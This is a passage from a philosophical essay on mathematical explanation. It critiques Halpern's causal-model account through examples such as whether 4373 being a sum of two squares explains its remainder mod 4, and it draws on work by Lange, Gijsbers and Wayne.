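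The first explanation also works backwards. Since 123284 is 123321 − 37, the divisibility of 123321 by 37 explains that of 123284 just as well.

Lange's later paper *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics* (2025) has an example that illustrates the point about information. In the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999, the digit 7 appears exactly 50,000 times. One way to prove this is to go through the list and count. This shows how much each number contributes to the total, so it is hard to see what more one could learn about what the total depends on. Another way is to add 0 to the list and write every number with five digits, so that 1 becomes 00001. Each of the ten digits then appears equally often, which gives 100,000 × 5 / 10 = 50,000 sevens. Lange considers the second proof far more explanatory. He uses the example against the view that proofs explain by revealing what a fact is grounded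 in, but it is an equal problem for theories about dependence.

### Halpern's replies

Halpern first replies that a model's variables represent only concepts salient to the agent, so the explanation that uses 123284 is available only to people who already have that number in mind.

This explains why people rarely offer the first explanation, but not why it is a poor one. Anyone who has read the list above has all three explanations in mind and can still see that subtracting 37 explains almost nothing. Lange also relies on salience, but he applies it to the result. The striking thing about 50,000 is that it is half of 100,000, and the second proof shows where both the half and the 100,000 come from. He can therefore rank two proofs for a reader who has seen both.

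Halpern's second reply is that explanations differ in quality, but his two measures of quality do not distinguish these three explanations. Each explanation can be given its own model, in which V = 1 if 37 divides 123321, A = 1 if 37 divides the other number, and the equation is V = A. An agent who knows this equation and learns that V = 1 can infer that A = 1. So A = 1 has probability 1 given the explanandum, and it satisfies both parts of EX1 in every setting. All three explanations therefore get the highest possible score on both measures, and all three are trivial because they fail EX4.

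Neither reply deals with asymmetry. Halpern's equations cannot be circular, so once the agent is certain of the model, 123284 and 123321 cannot explain each other. But the modeller achieves this by writing V = A rather than A = V. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues more generally that dependence can run both ways where explanation runs only one way, so a theory of explanation needs something besides dependence.

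### Reversing the model of 4373

In Halpern's models of 4373, the context determines whether the number is prime (P) and whether it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 (R), and an equation gives S, whether it is a sum of two squares. We can instead let the context determine P and S, and write an equation for R. The last digit of 4373 shows that it is odd. An odd sum of two squares is an even square (remainder 0) plus an odd one (remainder 1), so it leaves remainder 1, whether or not it is prime.

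This table gives what arithmetic implies in each direction, for any odd number:

| P | Other input (R or S) | S, computed from P and R | R, computed from P and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | not settled | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | not settled |

Arithmetic settles three of the four cases in both models, so the reversed model has at least as much support as Halpern's. One could prefer the reversed model because its two entries for S = 1 need only the short argument about remainders, while Halpern's entry for P = 1 and R = 1 needs the hard half of Fermat's theorem.

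Following Halpern, let the agent consider two models that differ only in the unsettled case. In N₁ the equation is R = S, and in N₂ it is R = max(S, 1 − P). Suppose the agent considers every combination of P and S possible. We can then check whether S = 1 explains R = 1:

- EX1(a). In N₁, setting S to 0 makes R equal to 0. The same is true in N₂ if P is 1. If P is 0 in N₂, one has to set S to 0 and P to 1 together, so S = 1 is part of a cause.
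- EX1(b). Setting S to 1 makes R equal to 1 in every setting.
- EX2 and EX3. There is only one conjunct, and S and R are both 1 in some settings.
- EX4. In N₂, R is 1 when P and S are both 0.

By Halpern's definition, then, "because it is a sum of two squares" is a full and nontrivial explanation of why 4373 leaves remainder 1, even for an agent who has already seen that R is 1. It is also shorter than Halpern's explanation of S = 1, since it does not mention primes.

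This is less strange than it sounds. Someone given the number as 62² + 23² might well ask why odd sums of two squares always leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and a good answer is that one square is even and the other is odd. If they were given the numeral 4373 instead, they would just divide by 4.

Suppose an agent is unsure of the direction and considers M₁, M₂, N₁ and N₂ all possible. In N₁ and N₂, no change to P or R affects S, so "P = 1 and R = 1" is at best a partial explanation of S = 1. Its score on EX1(a) is the probability that Halpern's direction is right, given that P, R and S are all 1. No further calculation about 4373 could raise this score, because the facts are the same in all four models.

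### Proof, generality and definition

Halpern views the equations as encoding the steps of a proof, which suggests that dependence should follow the order of proof. But Fermat's theorem has proofs in both directions, from R to S and from S to R.

Proofs by induction raise the same problem. They usually show that 0 has some property and that if a number has it, so does the next. Often one can also show that if a number has it, so does the one before, so a proof could start at 5 and work down to 0. Lange argued in 2009 that if such proofs were explanations, 0's having the property would explain why 5 has it, and vice versa. He concluded that inductive proofs generally do not explain. The first two explanations of 123321 have the same structure, with steps of 37. Dougherty, in *What inductive explanations could not be*, replies that the two orders are two presentations of one explanation. That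 may be right about induction, but it does not apply to 4373, because the two halves of Fermat's theorem have different proofs, one of which takes a few lines while the other took about a century to find.

If the more general fact should come first, the direction depends on whether we compare the connections between the properties or the properties themselves. Comparing the connections seems to favour the reversed model, because every odd sum of two squares leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, while the converse has exceptions (21, 33, 57, 69, 77 and 93 below 100) unless we restrict it to primes. But one could also argue that leaving remainder 1 should come first, because more odd numbers have that property.

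Definitions are a better guide to direction in some cases. By definition, a number is a sum of two squares if some pair of squares adds up to it, and 62² and 23² add up to 4373. This gives a reason for Halpern's arrow from D (4373 = 62² + 23²) to S (4373 is a sum of two squares). Definitions give no reason for an arrow between R and S, because remainders and sums of squares are not defined in terms of each other.

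### Choosing a different object

*A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation* (Gijsbers 2017) develops the idea about definitions into a full theory. A set is countable if its members can be matched one to one with some or all of the natural numbers. Georg Cantor found a way to match pairs of natural numbers one to one with single natural numbers, so the set of pairs is countable because the set of natural numbers is. The reverse argument is also valid, but no mathematician would use it to explain why the natural numbers are countable, because they are countable by definition. If mathematicians had defined "countable" by matching with pairs, the explanation would run in the other direction.

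Gijsbers calls the test for direction a quasi-intervention. One keeps the definitions fixed, varies an object or a property, and sees what has to change as a result. As in Steiner's account of explanatory proofs, one can look at a different number, such as the prime 4391, and needn't suppose that 4373 has a property it lacks.

This test does not give a direction for 4373. Among odd primes, a change of remainder always comes with a change in whether the number is a sum of two squares, and vice versa. Gijsbers relies on definitions to break such ties, but they do not settle this case.

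Gijsbers accepts that the direction can depend entirely on which sequence we choose to start with. Take the list 1, 5, 28, 3, 2, 47, 3 and its running totals 1, 6, 34, 37, 39, 86, 89. If we start with the list and define the totals from it, the totals rise because the numbers in the list are positive. We could instead start with the totals and define the list as the differences between them, and then the numbers in the list are positive because the totals rise.

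Gijsbers uses the example of a pressure cooker to show that this is not peculiar to mathematics. People explain the pressure inside by the temperature rather than the volume because they heat pressure cookers and seldom hit them, although denting the side with a hammer would also raise the pressure. The comparison is only partly successful. Habit affects which cause people mention, but it doesn't change the fact that the hammer blow would raise the pressure. With the two lists, only the choice of definition determines a direction.

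Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, instead bases the direction on the theoretical context of an explanation and on what a global theory counts as possible. That may work in physics, but arithmetic does not allow 4373 to have a different remainder or to fail to be a sum of two squares, so what arithmetic counts as possible does not show which of R and S depends on the other.

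Halpern could accept that the direction depends on the agent, as much else does in his account. An agent who starts from the numeral and wonders about squares would use Halpern's models, and one who starts from the squares would use the reversed models. The drawback is that neither agent could be wrong about what depends on what.

### Letting earlier facts change

An intervention affects only the variables that depend on the one it sets. People sometimes backtrack instead, letting earlier variables change to fit a supposition. For example, many would say that if the barometer had read "low", a storm would have been coming. Halpern and Pass cite work by von Kügelgen and colleagues on cases where the imagined situation keeps the actual causal laws but has different background conditions.

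Halpern and Pass's definition of cause, which uses conditionals instead of equations, can allow backtracking or forbid it. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's reaches it first, Billy's throw is ordinarily not a cause of the bottle breaking. But suppose that in the closest alternative where Billy does not throw, the context is different and Suzy does not throw either. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Holding the context fixed restores the usual verdict.

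Backtracking removes the asymmetry in the 4373 example. If we keep Fermat's theorem, hold P at 1, and suppose that S is 0, then R has to be 0. S = 1 is therefore a cause of R = 1, even if we started with Halpern's equations. Forbidding backtracking restores Halpern's direction of dependence, but only because he put R in the context. The context in the rock-throwing example represents what happened before the throws, whereas the context for 4373 contains whatever the modeller decided to put there.

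Backtracking also changes what it means to suppose that 4373 is not prime. If P depends on the eighteen trial divisions, an ordinary intervention sets P to 0 without changing the divisions, so 4373 is composite but has none of the factors that would make it composite. This is why there was no reason to prefer M₁, where S is then 0, to M₂, where S is then 1.

With backtracking, at least one of the divisions has to leave no remainder. Suppose that 4373 would then be the product of two different primes and would still leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Then either both primes leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 3. By a generalisation of Fermat's theorem, a number is a sum of two squares exactly when each of its prime factors with remainder 3 occurs an even number of times. So S is 1 if both primes leave remainder 1, and 0 if both leave remainder 3. The agent's uncertainty between M₁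 and M₂ becomes uncertainty about which factors 4373 would have had, which seems more sensible.

But one still has to decide how far back the changes may go. Gijsbers raises this question about an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, whose area is √3/4. If one side had length 2, the area would depend on what else stayed the same. It would be √3 if the angles stayed the same, and 0 if the other two sides did, because the triangle would collapse into a line.

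Since 3 × 1457 is 4371 and 3 × 1458 is 4374, making 4373 divisible by 3 would require changing the multiplication table. To keep the table, we have to change the number instead. The next two numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 are both composite. 4377 is 3 × 1459 and is not a sum of two squares, while 4381 is 13 × 337 and equals 66² + 5². Ordinary arithmetic settles both cases, but they give opposite answers, and neither number is 4373.
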